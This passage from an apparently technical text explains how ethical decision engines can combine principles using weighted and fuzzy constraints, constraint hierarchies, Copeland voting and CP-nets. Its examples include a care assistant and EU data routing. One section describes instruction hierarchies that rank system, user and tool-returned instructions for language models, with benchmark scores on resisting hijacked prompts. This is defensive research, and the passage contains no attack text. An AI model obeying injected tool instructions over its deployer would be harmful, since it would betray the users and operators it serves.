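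Suppose the clinic finds a way to send the weekly summary automatically and include only the number of missed doses. Its costs fall from (2, 2, 2) to (2, 0, 0). The new version is better, but both versions have a worst cost of 2, so an engine that uses the worst-cost rule treats them as equal and may return either. Bistarelli and Rossi call this the *drowning effect*, because the worst cost drowns out the others. If the assistant cannot avoid some breach that costs 2, no other breach that costs 2 or less affects the decision.

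Two desirable properties of a combination rule conflict, so a cleverer version of the same rule would not help. A rule is *idempotent* if combining a grade with itself changes nothing, as when the lower of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8. It is *strictly monotonic* if making one grade worse always makes the total worse, unless the total is already unacceptable. Bistarelli, Montanari and colleagues prove that no rule can have both properties if any grade a lies between the best and the worst. Combining a with the best grade gives a. If the best grade is then replaced with a, strict monotonicity requires the total to be worse than a, but idempotence requires it to be exactly a. They also show that when all grades are comparable, the worst-case rule is the only idempotent one.

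Strict monotonicity seems the more important of the two for ethics. If one option breaks fewer principles than another and is otherwise identical, an engine should prefer it. Designers can keep most of the worst-cost rule's protection by using *lexicographic constraints*, which compare the worst costs first, then the second worst, and so on. Under that rule (2, 0, 0) beats (2, 2, 2), and the agreed summary still wins among the original three options. The order of comparison depends on how severe each breach is, so unlike a "safety first" rule, this one gives no principle a fixed priority.

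### Counting one concern twice

Idempotence has a practical advantage. Under the worst-cost rule, listing a concern twice has no more effect than listing it once, whereas addition counts its cost twice.

Suppose one designer writes "do not pester the patient" and another writes "respect the patient's time". Each constraint gives the record a penalty of 0, the note 3 and the summary 2, which are the burden scores. The totals are now 6 for the record and 8 for both the note and the summary, so the engine sends the whole record, which has the lowest total. The second rule has doubled the weight of burden without anyone deciding to do so, and the result is the largest breach of privacy.

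Constraints that overlap without being exact copies can have a similar effect. Adding a constraint that already follows from the others never changes an idempotent problem, such as a fuzzy one, but it can change a weighted one (proving this is an exercise in Schiex's notes). In Hosobe and Satoh's data-transfer example, four of the six norms concern privacy, so a plain sum with equal weights would give privacy two-thirds of the total weight. That may be right if the four norms protect against different harms, but the number of norms about a value is not evidence of how much it matters. A sensible precaution is to decide the total weight of each concern first and then divide it among the constraints that express it.

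### Searching for the lowest total

A table is enough for three options, but not for a million outcomes. Solvers usually handle large weighted problems with *branch and bound*. The solver sets one feature at a time and keeps a running total of the penalties. When that total reaches the penalty of the best complete outcome found so far, the solver backtracks and tries another value.

Consider again the care assistant's three yes-or-no decisions: whether to ask for consent, share the record and name the patient. Let failing to ask cost 4, withholding the record cost 5 and naming the patient cost 2. The consent form carries the patient's name, so asking, sharing and leaving the patient unnamed is impossible. The search goes like this:

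1. The solver tries asking and sharing, which cost nothing so far. Leaving the patient unnamed is impossible, so it names the patient. This completes an outcome with a total of 2, the best so far.
2. It goes back and tries asking and withholding. The running total is already 5, so it drops this line without considering the name.
3. It goes back further and tries not asking. The running total is already 4, so it drops all four outcomes that begin this way.

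The solver has proved that asking, sharing and naming the patient is best after completing only one of the eight outcomes. The proof works only because combining grades never improves them. If a later constraint could remove 3 penalty points for some good deed, a partial outcome that the solver abandoned might have been the best.

Solvers save more work by estimating the penalties still to come. Schiex describes a simple estimate that adds up the lowest penalty that any value of each undecided feature would bring. According to *Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Cooper, de Givry and Schiex, 2020), combining search with methods that tighten these estimates generally gives the best results in practice. *Local search* instead starts with a complete outcome and repeatedly changes a few features. It is easier to build but cannot guarantee the best outcome, so an ethical engine that relied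 on it could break a principle unnecessarily without anyone knowing.

Even with these methods, finding the lowest total is NP-hard in general, including when every feature has only two values and every constraint links only two features. This follows from the NP-hardness of a problem called Max-2SAT, in which the task is to make as many statements as possible true from a list of two-part statements such as "ask or withhold". If each false statement has a penalty of 1, the outcome with the lowest total penalty solves Max-2SAT.

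Fuzzy problems with the same restrictions are easy to solve. The solver picks a threshold, say 0.5, and forbids every combination with a lower grade. This leaves only hard constraints, which a fast method can solve when the features are two-valued and linked in pairs. The solver raises the threshold if there is a solution and lowers it if not. With 16 different grades, about four rounds are enough to find the best outcome.

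Fuzzy problems are also easy, whatever the number of values, if the links between features form a tree, meaning that they contain no loops. Loreggia and colleagues draw a small example with three features in a row, x, y and z, each of which can be a or b. A solver can work inwards from the ends. For each value of y, it finds the best grade available on either side and combines these with y's own grade:

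| Value of y | y's own grade | Best link to x | Best link to z | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.9 (x = a) | 0.9 (z = a) | 0.4 |
| b | 0.7 | 0.8 (x = a) | 0.5 (z = b) | 0.5 |

The best outcome is therefore x = a, y = b, z = b, with a grade of 0.5. The solver never has to undo a choice, because once y is fixed, x and z have no influence on each other. A tree of 20 two-valued features has 19 links with four combinations each, so the solver checks 76 combinations instead of about a million outcomes.

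Weighted problems on a tree are easy for the same reason, with sums in place of lowest grades. Cooper and colleagues explain how the method extends to problems with loops. The solver removes one feature at a time and replaces it with a new constraint on the features it was linked to. The work grows exponentially with the largest number of features that any such constraint covers, not with the size of the whole problem. The rule about the consent form links asking, sharing and naming in a loop, but a few small loops like this add little work. Hosobe and Satoh's example has only 32 outcomes, which a program could list. Problems would become difficult with dozens of features and principles that link many of them at once.

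## What changes when principles are ranked in levels instead of weighed?

A *constraint hierarchy* sorts principles into levels of importance, and a lower level matters only when outcomes tie on every level above it. If safety ranks above privacy, designers don't have to decide how many breaches of privacy are as bad as one breach of safety, but they also can't trade a little safety for a lot of privacy. *Constraint hierarchies* (Borning, Freeman-Benson and Wilson, 1992) works out the theory for programming languages and user interfaces, where a program often cannot satisfy every layout request at once.

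### From the top level down

The top level, H₀, contains the hard constraints. Soft constraints go on any number of levels below it (H₁, H₂ and so on). For each constraint, an error function gives an outcome a score of 0 if it fully satisfies the constraint and a higher score the further it falls short. The engine keeps the outcomes with no error on any hard constraint and returns those that no other remaining outcome beats. One outcome beats another if it is better on some level and equal on every level above.

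The care assistant in the earlier example has to tell a clinic about missed doses. Its penalties for safety, privacy and burden were (0, 6, 0) for sending the whole record, (1, 1, 3) for asking repeatedly and sending a short note, and (2, 2, 2) for an agreed weekly summary. The assistant still sends the whole record when safety is on H₁, privacy on H₂ and burden on H₃, but it sends the note when privacy is on top.

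Because lower levels only break ties, their influence depends on how finely the designers measure the upper ones. If they score safety to the nearest hundredth, ties will be rare and privacy will rarely affect the decision. If they replace the safety score with a yes-or-no constraint, "safety cost no higher than 1", the record and the note tie on safety, and the note is chosen because it is better on privacy. Barták (1998), in *Guide to Constraint Programming*, calls a rule for comparing outcomes a *predicate* comparator if it registers only whether an outcome satisfies a constraint, and a *metric* comparator if it registers how far the outcome falls short. Designers who rank their principles in the same order can still get different decisions if they use different kinds of comparator.

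In a hierarchy, a new low-level constraint can't upset the priorities above it, as a new constraint with a large weight can in a weighted system. But a new constraint at a higher level can produce an answer that was not previously acceptable, whereas adding a constraint to a system of only hard constraints can only shorten the list of acceptable outcomes. In Barták's example, the weak constraint X = a gives the solution a, and adding the strong constraint X = b changes the solution to b. A hospital that adds an important rule therefore has to recompute its decisions from scratch, as it would with weights.

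A hierarchy can have no best outcome when there are infinitely many to choose from. For example, if the assistant must wait a nonzero time before contacting the clinic but should wait as little as possible, it could always halve whatever delay it picks. If there are finitely many outcomes and at least one meets the hard constraints, there is always a best outcome.

### Principles that share a level

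Designers often put several principles on one level because they cannot or will not rank them. The engine then needs a rule for comparing outcomes within the level, and Barták describes three families of rules. Suppose the medicine is only a vitamin supplement, so the designers put privacy and burden together on H₁ and safety on H₂. The choice of rule then determines the decision:

| Rule | How it compares outcomes on a level | Result |
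|---|---|---|
| Locally better | One outcome must be at least as good on every constraint and better on one | All three options are solutions |
| Regionally better | As above, but if neither outcome wins, the next level decides | Whole record |
| Globally better, by sum | The lower total cost wins | Note |
| Globally better, by worst cost | The lower maximum cost wins | Summary |

The note and the summary both have a sum of 4, and the note then ranks higher on safety. So a hierarchy removes the need for exchange rates between levels, but the principles within each level still have to be weighed against each other.

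### Levels with no agreed order

If the designers can't say which of two levels matters more, they can leave the order incomplete. The engine then finds the solutions for every complete order that respects the priorities they did state, and returns all the solutions together. For three levels with no stated priorities, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 such orders.

If safety, privacy and burden are three unranked levels, the record wins whenever safety or burden comes first, and the note wins whenever privacy does. The engine returns those two. The summary never wins because it is not the best option on any single principle. But when each principle is graded separately, no option is at least as good as another on every principle, so none is beaten outright. Keeping only the options that win under some order is therefore stricter than discarding only those that are beaten outright, and it tends to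 discard compromises. A nurse choosing from the engine's list would never see the summary, the only option that does not do badly on any principle.

### Letting norms vote

In *Modelling Integration of Responsible AI Values for Ethical Decision Making*, Taheri, Bourgne and Ganascia (2023) write that putting goodness on a numerical scale can be reasonable but may also bring in arbitrary quantities that bias the decision. In their framework, each norm only ranks the options, with 1 as the best rank, and related norms form a class such as privacy or fairness. Hosobe and Satoh turned these rankings into a new kind of soft constraint, the *norm constraint*, and the classes into levels of a constraint hierarchy.

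Norms on the same level vote, using a method called *Copeland's rule*. For two outcomes x and y, let w(x, y) be the number of norms on the level that rank x strictly above y. Then x earns

- 1 point against y if w(x, y) > w(y, x),
- ½ point if the two numbers are equal,
- 0 points otherwise.

The *Copeland score* g(x, Hᵢ) is the sum of outcome x's points against all its rivals on level Hᵢ. Outcome x beats outcome y overall if g(x, H_k) > g(y, H_k) for some level H_k and their scores are equal on every level above H_k. *Solving Soft Constraints for Multi-Criteria Ethical Reasoning*, by Hosobe and Satoh, gives this definition, correcting a misprinted index in their earlier paper.

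Voting avoids invented numbers but discards real information about severity. If safety, privacy and burden share one level, the whole record beats both the note and the summary on two of the three norms. The record scores 2, the note 1 and the summary 0, so the assistant sends the record. Its privacy penalty of 6 counts only as a third place. Two slight concerns can therefore outvote a grave one, so a grave concern needs its own level.

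### Routing data through Europe

The data-routing problem that Hosobe and Satoh solved by hand shows how much the arrangement of levels can matter. Eight outcomes meet its hard constraints, and they differ only in which process they run and whether the nodes that carry the data out and the result back are inside or outside the European Union (EU).

Two of the six norms, on using less data and less sensitive data, rank all eight outcomes equally and so have no effect. The other four give these ranks and scores when all the norms share one level:

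| Route out and back | Process | Transfer safety | Node safety | Lack of bias | Efficiency | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the EU both ways | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7.0 |
| One way inside, one outside (two outcomes) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5.0 each |
| Outside both ways | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Inside the EU both ways | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| One way inside, one outside (two outcomes) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 each |
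| Outside both ways | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.0 |

Staying inside the EU with process 1 beats all seven other outcomes, but only because the same safety ranking is counted twice. The columns for transfer safety and node safety are identical, so when two routes differ in safety, the safer one gets two votes and the faster one gets one. If one of those columns is removed, each route gets one vote. All four outcomes that use process 1 then tie at 5.5, including the one that sends data outside the EU both ways.

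Putting privacy, fairness and performance on separate levels solves this problem. Both safety norms belong to the privacy level, and their rankings are identical, so removing one changes nothing. The overlap could still cause a problem within that level if a third privacy norm disagreed with them.

Hosobe and Satoh considered all six orders of privacy, performance and fairness, with each principle on its own level. Staying inside the EU with process 1 is best whenever privacy ranks above performance, and going outside both ways with process 1 is best whenever performance ranks above privacy. The position of fairness makes no difference, because process 1 is less biased and does no worse on the other two levels. The only ethical question a company using this model would have to settle is whether privacy ranks above performance.

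If nobody decides how to rank the three levels, the engine returns both of these outcomes, whereas putting all six norms on one level returned only the EU route. Treating principles as equally important therefore gives a different answer here from leaving their ranking undecided. One of the two outcomes returned by the unranked version scored only 2.5 in the single vote, and that version omits the mixed routes, which came second with 5.0.

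### When a losing option changes the decision

An option's Copeland score adds up its points against every other option, so it depends on which options are available. Suppose the care assistant's designers put safety and privacy on H₁ and burden on H₂, and the only options are the record and the note. The record is better on safety and the note is better on privacy, so each scores ½. Burden breaks the tie, and the assistant sends the record.

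Now the clinic adds the weekly summary. It is worse than the note on both safety and privacy, so the note earns a full point against it. The summary is worse than the record on safety but better on privacy, so the record earns only half a point against it. The scores on H₁ become 1.5 for the note, 1 for the record and ½ for the summary. The assistant sends the note, although nothing about the record or the note has changed.

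The reversal comes from the voting arithmetic. No one has stated a principle here that makes an option's permissibility depend on the alternatives, as the rule against taking the biggest piece of cake does. The reversal could happen because a planner generated one more plan than usual or because a legal rule removed a plan that would have lost anyway. An outcome that beats every rival is safe when plans are removed, since it still beats the rivals that remain. Designers could have the engine report when its choice doesn't beat every rival.

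### A ranking that does not follow from its rules

Taheri and colleagues tried their framework on three invented job-recommendation systems. System 1 has the best performance, System 2 uses data about political beliefs, and System 3 processes data on a small scale but performs worst. The framework ranks the systems under four sets of priorities among privacy, fairness and performance. System 1 always comes first in the published results, but it ties with System 3 under one set of priorities and with System 2 under another. The researchers take these changes as evidence that the framework can reflect people's differing moral priorities.

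The changes in ranking appear to result from a programming error. Applying Copeland's rule and lexicographic order to the paper's starting ranks puts System 1 first, System 3 second and System 2 third under all four sets of priorities. The program in the appendix adds up points as a set, which counts equal numbers only once, so a system that beats two rivals scores no more than a system that beats one. The program also never uses a less important group of norms to break a tie in a more important one. A calculation with these two faults reproduces every published ranking.

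The approach still works. For instance, putting privacy first would rank System 3 first. But the example doesn't demonstrate what the paper claims, and the faulty output looked plausible enough to be published. Hosobe and Satoh use the standard definition of lexicographic order, and recalculating their routing scores by hand gives the published numbers.

### How long the voting takes

Hosobe and Satoh later wrote what they believe is the first program to solve such hierarchies in their framework. An existing solver, Z3, finds all outcomes that meet the hard constraints. Their own code then computes the Copeland scores, goes through each possible order of the levels, and collects the winners.

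To test its speed, Hosobe and Satoh enlarged the routing problem by adding more nodes that the data has to pass through on the way out and back. The number of norms stayed at six. These are the mean times over ten runs on an Apple M3 processor, with all the norms on one level:

| Features | Outcomes that meet the hard constraints | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 7.0 milliseconds |
| 7 | 32 | 13.1 milliseconds |
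| 9 | 128 | 59.7 milliseconds |
| 11 | 512 | 968.1 milliseconds |
| 13 | 2,048 | 24.2 seconds |

Arranging the norms in three levels made little difference to the running time, which was 26 to 27 seconds for the largest problem. Hosobe and Satoh attribute the long times to comparing every outcome with every other. Each step in the table multiplies the number of outcomes by four and the number of pairs by about sixteen, and the last step multiplied the time by twenty-five. Even if the next step multiplied the time by only sixteen, a problem with fifteen features would take more than six minutes. An assistant deciding whether to contact a clinic could perhaps wait that long, but fifteen yes-or-no features is not many.

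The test problem allows a shortcut, though, because the norms depend only on how many of the chosen nodes lie outside the EU and on which process runs. The 2,048 outcomes therefore have only 22 different sets of ranks, and an engine that grouped outcomes with the same ranks would compare 231 pairs of groups instead of about 2.1 million pairs of outcomes. Less regular problems may not allow this grouping. Hosobe and Satoh suggest branch and bound, which suits Copeland scores less well than penalties because a solver can add up the penalties of a partly built outcome, but the outcome's Copeland score depends on other outcomes that the solver may not have built yet. The experiment measured only speed, on variants of a single artificial problem.

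### Conflicting instructions for language models

Researchers have recently applied a similar ordering to the instructions that language models receive. A company that deploys a model writes a *system prompt*, users add requests, and documents or software tools return text that may contain further instructions. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranks these sources in that order in three levels of authority, with the system prompt highest. If the system prompt requires answers in JSON, a structured data format, and the user asks for plain text, the model should use JSON.

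The method has four steps:

1. A rule-based program splits the text into single instructions and labels each with its level.
2. A language model, GPT-5-mini, checks each pair of instructions for a contradiction.
3. Z3 selects the instructions to keep. A hard constraint forbids keeping both halves of a contradictory pair, and among the selections that remain Z3 maximises the total weight.
4. The model being tested receives a new prompt with the selected instructions and a notice about those that were overruled.

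An instruction at authority level A, where 0 is the highest, has the weight B^(K−A). Here K is the number of levels and B is a large number. These large weights again imitate strict priority. With B = 100, one system instruction outweighs 99 user instructions.

Maximising also keeps instructions that conflict only with overruled ones. Suppose the system prompt says to answer in English, the user asks for French, and a retrieved style guide asks for American spelling. Z3 drops the user's request and keeps the style guide, which no longer conflicts with anything. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) instead defines the instructions in force as those that don't conflict with any instruction of higher authority. That definition excludes the style guide because it conflicts with the request for French, even though that request has itself been overruled. Z3's answer seems more sensible here.

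Yang and colleagues offer no rule for conflicts within a level because they consider these relatively rare in practice. Their formula would keep whichever combination retains more instructions, so it doesn't favor either side when only two instructions conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) allows any number of levels and gives priority to the later instruction when two at the same level conflict. This rule is easy to apply to text in a prompt, but it would be a strange way to choose between two ethical principles.

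Yang and colleagues tested the method on a public set of tasks with conflicting instructions. The table gives scores out of 100 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, when instructions conflict. *Chain of thought* means the model reasons in writing before it answers and does not use the solver.

| Task | Model alone | Chain of thought | With solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the messaging tool Slack | 1.0 | 80.0 | 77.0 |
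| Using a web page | 1.9 | 39.8 | 36.2 |
| Following rules over several turns | 26.6 | 25.2 | 32.6 |
| Following rules in one turn | 33.5 | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Detecting a language | 4.5 | 39.0 | 4.6 |
| Resisting a hijacked prompt | 13.1 | 8.5 | 13.8 |

The solver made a large difference to tool use but little difference to most other tasks. On Qwen3-4B, chain of thought did slightly better at tool use without GPT-5-mini's help. With Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, the solver had a clearer advantage on web pages, scoring 12.7 against 9.2 for chain of thought, while on Slack the two were close, at 32 and 30. The solver also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on the Slack task from 83 to 71 when the instructions agreed with each other.

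In the language detection task, the system prompt tells the model to identify a language, but the user asks for a summary. The solver, Z3, can guarantee the best selection only for the contradictions it is given. With the right ones, it would have removed the user's request, so the failure must come from splitting the text, detecting the conflict, or getting the model to follow the new prompt.

That list contains errors. In a test on 200 pairs of instructions, half of them contradictory, GPT-5-mini was right 89.5% of the time. Its published precision implies that it missed 12 of the 100 contradictions and reported about 9 that did not exist. A smaller specialised model missed only 1 but reported 24 that did not exist. Yang and colleagues chose GPT-5-mini for its higher accuracy. The other model might be the better choice for a safety rule, because a missed contradiction leaves the forbidden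 instruction in the prompt, while a false alarm usually causes a harmless request to be dropped.

To avoid running the solver every time, Yang and colleagues trained models on 43,380 examples labelled with the solver's decisions. The most successful version, which learned from pairs of good and bad answers, raised Qwen3-4B's language-detection score from 4.5 to 70.7 when instructions conflicted. The same training lowered Llama's score on that task from 95.4 to 47.9 when the instructions agreed. The solver also lists the instructions it kept and dropped so that people can check them, which a trained model does not do.

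The levels in this work differ from ethical ones because an instruction's level depends on who gave it. A preference for JSON in the system prompt therefore outranks a user's request for privacy. A company that wanted privacy to come first would have to write that into the system prompt, and the hierarchy would not resolve a conflict between that instruction and another one there.

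## How does a CP-net express principles that depend on circumstances?

Sharing a patient's record may be right if the patient has agreed and wrong otherwise. In a CP-net, designers can make the ranking of sharing and not sharing depend on the patient's consent, without using penalties or levels. But the links between features also give some features priority over others, which the designers may not notice or want.

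### The graph and its tables

In Boutilier and colleagues' definition, a CP-net's graph has an arrow from one feature to another if the ranking of the second feature's values depends on the value of the first. The first feature is called a *parent* of the second. Each feature's table has one row for every combination of its parents' values, so a feature without parents needs one row, and a feature with three two-valued parents needs eight.

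Suppose the care assistant always sends the clinic a short notice when a patient misses a dose. It has to decide whether to ask for the patient's consent (k), whether to attach the medication record (s), and whether to put the patient's name on the notice (d). To keep the example small, assume that every patient agrees when asked and that there are no hard constraints, so all eight outcomes are possible.

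| Decision | Circumstance | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for consent | any | k | not-k |
| Share the record | k | s | not-s |
| Share the record | not-k | not-s | s |
| Name the patient | s | d | not-d |
| Name the patient | not-s | not-d | d |

Naming depends on sharing because the clinic needs a name to file a record but not to count missed doses. The graph is a chain from consent to sharing to naming.

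Every row applies *ceteris paribus*, or "all else being equal". Boutilier and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table would be better than a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one. Likewise, the row for sharing after consent ranks (k, s, d) above (k, not-s, d), because these outcomes differ only in sharing. By itself, the row doesn't rank (k, s, not-d) against (k, not-s, d), because they also differ in naming.

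### Sweeping for the best outcome

To find the best outcome, an engine goes through the features from parents to children and picks the best value for each, given its earlier choices. Here it first chooses to ask. It then chooses to share, which is better when it asks, and to name, which is better when it shares, so the optimum is (k, s, d).

If a net has no cycles and its tables have no ties or blank rows, this sweep always finds the one outcome that dominates all the others. This is because any other outcome can be turned into this one by going through the features in the same order and resetting each to its best value, and every change along the way is an improvement. The engine processes each feature once, so twenty features take twenty steps.

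The sweep also works when circumstances have already settled some features. If the patient is asleep and the assistant can't ask, the engine starts from not-k and arrives at (not-k, not-s, not-d), an anonymous notice without the record. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University used the same method to arrange medical records on a screen. In one example, a physician's CP-net covers six items, including a CT scan, an X-ray and some notes. The scan is hidden at first, and the engine shows a processed version of the X-ray. When a reader zooms in on part of the scan, the engine sweeps again, switches to the plain X-ray and adds a summary of the notes.

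Extra processors don't help much with a sweep. *More Complexity Results about Reasoning over (m)CP-nets* (Malizia, 2018) shows how to turn any logic circuit into a CP-net whose optimum contains the circuit's output, so a sweep is as hard to divide among processors as evaluating a circuit. This could matter for an enormous net, but not for one with a few dozen ethical features.

### Ordering all eight outcomes

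A *worsening flip* changes one feature to a less preferred value according to its table. One outcome *dominates* another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second. The five rows allow twelve worsening flips, four for each feature, and the chains they form give this order:

| Position | Ask? | Share? | Name? | Tables broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | none |
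| 2 | yes | yes | no | naming |
| 3 | yes | no | no | sharing |
| 4 or 5 | yes | no | yes | sharing, naming |
| 4 or 5 | no | no | no | consent |
| 6 | no | no | yes | consent, naming |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | consent, sharing |
| 8 | no | yes | no | all three |

Eight outcomes make 28 pairs, and all but one are comparable. The exception is the pair (k, not-s, d) and (not-k, not-s, not-d). In the first outcome, the assistant asks for consent, withholds the record and names the patient. In the second, it sends an anonymous notice without asking for consent.

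No chain of worsening flips connects these two outcomes in either direction. Consent has no parents, so asking is always better than not asking. A worsening chain that starts at not-k therefore can never return to k, which rules out a chain from the anonymous notice to the named one. In the other direction, (k, not-s, d) has only one worsening flip, to (not-k, not-s, d). The only worsening flips from there are to attach the record and then remove the name, which ends at (not-k, s, not-d), the worst outcome. This chain never passes through (not-k, not-s, not-d).

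No method could order this pair of outcomes from the tables alone. Boutilier and colleagues prove that, in a net without cycles, a chain exists exactly when every complete ranking that agrees with the tables puts the first outcome above the second. Of the 40,320 strict rankings of eight outcomes, two agree with these tables, and they differ only in the order of this pair.

The assistant could well face this choice, for example if the record system is down and the clinic takes consent only on a form with the patient's name. It would then have to give up either consent or anonymity, and the tables don't determine which. The designers could settle this by adding a statement of importance, which is allowed in *TCP-nets*, an extension of CP-nets by Brafman and Domshlak. The statement "Consent matters more than naming" would rank the named notice first. A conditional statement, that anonymity matters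 more than consent when the record stays private, would rank the anonymous notice first.

### A mistake at the bottom of the order

The last two positions in the table look wrong. If the assistant shares the record without asking, naming the patient ranks above using a case number, although naming is more intrusive. When the designers decided that a shared record should carry a name, they were thinking of patients who had agreed. But sharing is the only parent of naming, so the preference applies to every shared record, including those shared without asking.

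The designers can correct this by making consent a second parent of naming and ranking anonymity higher whenever the assistant hasn't asked. Naming's table grows from two rows to four, and sharing a named record without asking becomes the worst outcome, but only 25 of the 28 pairs are now comparable. For example, when the assistant hasn't asked, the engine can no longer rank sending an anonymous record against sending a named notice with no record.

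The optimum is (k, s, d) in both versions, so designers who tested only the best outcome would miss the mistake. They could find it by reading the tables, because each row lists the circumstances in which it applies. Loreggia and colleagues see conditional statements as one advantage of using CP-nets for ethics. They acknowledge the view that ethical principles should be absolute, but reply that people's judgements depend on context, as in dilemmas about diverting a runaway trolley towards one person to save several others.

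### Parents take priority

An arrow makes breaking the parent's table worse than breaking the child's. For example, the outcome (k, s, not-d) breaks only the naming table. Withholding the record changes it to (k, not-s, not-d), which breaks only the sharing table, because anonymity is now the better choice. This change is a worsening flip, so the new outcome ranks lower, although the designers never stated that sharing matters more than naming.

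These unstated priorities determine much of the ranking. If the three features had no arrows between them, only 19 of the 28 pairs of outcomes would be comparable, compared with 27 in the chain. Giving consent priority over the other two decisions is probably desirable here.

It can also be badly wrong. Consider an assistant that can contact a patient by text or by phone, and can mention the medicine or leave it out. Patients find texts slightly more convenient. A text should leave the medicine out, because a relative might see the screen, while a phone call should mention it. If the channel is the parent, the engine ranks the outcomes like this:

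1. a text that leaves the medicine out;
2. a text that mentions it;
3. a call that mentions it;
4. a call that leaves it out.

A text that exposes the patient's treatment therefore ranks above a good phone call. The row that ranks texts above calls is wrong. It doesn't hold with all else equal, because a call is better if the message mentions the medicine.

Declaring the two channels equally good doesn't help, because no ranking would then agree with the tables. The tables rank a text without the medicine above a text with it, and a call with the medicine above a call without it. If the channels were equally good, a text with the medicine would be as good as a call with it, and a call without the medicine would be as good as a text without it. A text without the medicine would then have to be better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever designers are indifferent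 between two values of a parent but the child's ranking depends on which value the parent takes.

Leaving the channel's row blank is safe, because the engine then treats text and phone as incomparable rather than equal. The sweep branches there and returns two undominated outcomes, the text without the medicine and the call with it. Each further blank row can double the number of outcomes, up to 2^n for n two-valued features.

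### Rankings that no acyclic net allows

The designers probably want this ranking, from best to worst: a text that doesn't mention the medicine, a call that does, a call that doesn't, and a text that does. No CP-net without cycles is consistent with this ranking.

Two yes-or-no features give four outcomes and 24 possible strict rankings. Acyclic nets can produce eight of these exactly. Another eight are consistent with nets that have no arrows, but those nets leave the middle two outcomes incomparable. The last eight, including the one the designers want, contradict every acyclic net. In these eight, the best and second-best outcomes differ in both features, but a CP-net can produce a complete ranking only if each outcome differs from the next in a single feature.

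The problem grows with the number of features. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014, first published in 2008), Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues report that for two-valued features, the rankings that agree with some acyclic net are exponentially fewer than all possible rankings. Loreggia and colleagues therefore caution that a CP-net may only approximate the "true" ethical ordering. The phone example suggests that the approximation can fail in ordinary cases. Soft constraints, by contrast, can represent any partial order.

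### Features that depend on each other

Designers can also make each feature a parent of the other. In the phone example, the ranking of the channels would then depend on the message, with a call preferred if the assistant mentions the medicine and a text preferred if it doesn't. This creates a cycle in the graph, but the tables are still consistent with the ranking that the designers want. Goldsmith and colleagues give the similar case of a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and also prefers meat with red wine and fish with white wine. Each case has two undominated outcomes. The net still can't represent the slight convenience of texts, so the engine can't choose between the text without the medicine and the call with it.

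Other cycles leave no best outcome at all. Say the assistant keeps either a detailed log or a brief one, and the clinic's staff either read it or don't. Staff should read a detailed log but shouldn't spend time on a brief one. If staff will read the log, a brief one protects the patient's privacy. If they won't, a detailed one is better, in case somebody has to investigate later. All four statements are reasonable, but together they go round in a circle:

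1. If the log is detailed and unread, it would be better for staff to read it.
2. If it is detailed and staff read it, a brief log would be better.
3. If it is brief and staff read it, it would be better for them not to.
4. If it is brief and unread, a detailed log would be better, which leads back to the start.

Every outcome here dominates every outcome, including itself. An engine that kept improving its choice would never stop. A sweep couldn't begin, because neither feature comes before the other. The phone example avoids this because its two tables favor the same combinations. Here, one table favors reading detailed logs and the other keeping detailed logs that nobody reads.

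Circles are harder to see when they are longer than this circle of four. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that checking whether a CP-net is free of such circles is *PSPACE-complete*. Roughly, this means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Finding an undominated outcome doesn't show that the principles are consistent. One of their examples, with three features and some blank rows, has an undominated outcome and four others that dominate each other in a circle.

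Boutilier and colleagues mostly set cyclic nets aside. They found it hard to think of natural examples, because a cycle implies that all its features are equally important, and noted that designers can often merge the features into one. Merging works well for the phone example, since a single feature with four values can be ranked exactly as the designers want. But merging five two-valued features means ranking 32 combinations in every row, which loses most of the compactness that made a CP-net attractive.

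### Comparing two outcomes

Comparing two given outcomes can be much harder than sweeping for the best one. The engine has to find a chain of flips between them or establish that there is none, and a variable may have to flip and later flip back along the way. For example, (k, s, not-d) dominates (not-k, s, d), and the assistant shares the record in both. But in every worsening chain from the first to the second, the assistant switches to withholding the record and later back to sharing it, because adding the name is a worsening flip only while the assistant withholds the record.

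If no feature has more than one parent and every feature has two values, the engine can find such a chain without ever having to backtrack. It starts from the outcome that may be worse and improves it, working from the bottom of the graph upwards:

1. The engine starts at (not-k, s, d). Naming already has its best value for a shared record, so the engine moves up to sharing. Without consent, withholding is better, so it changes s to not-s.
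2. Anonymity is now better, so it changes d to not-d. This matches the target, (k, s, not-d), and the engine doesn't touch naming again.
3. Sharing can't improve without consent, so the engine changes not-k to k.
4. With consent, sharing improves to s. Every feature now matches the target, so the target dominates the starting outcome.

In more complicated graphs, the engine may have to guess which of several parents to flip first, and it can't always reverse a wrong guess. The difficulty depends on the graph's shape. The results below for acyclic graphs come from Boutilier and colleagues and assume two-valued features with a limited number of parents. The result for cyclic graphs comes from Goldsmith and colleagues.

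| Graph | Difficulty of comparing two outcomes |
|---|---|
| Each feature has at most one parent | time grows with the square of the number of features |
| No loops, even if the direction of the arrows is ignored | polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two features | NP-complete |
| Any acyclic graph | at least as hard as NP-complete problems; the exact difficulty was open in 2004 |
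| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete, even if the tables are consistent |

Goldsmith and colleagues reach their result by translating planning problems into CP-nets. Outcomes correspond to states of the world, improving flips to actions, and a chain of flips to a plan. Their construction gives some features many parents. They leave open whether the problem is equally hard when the number of parents has a fixed limit.

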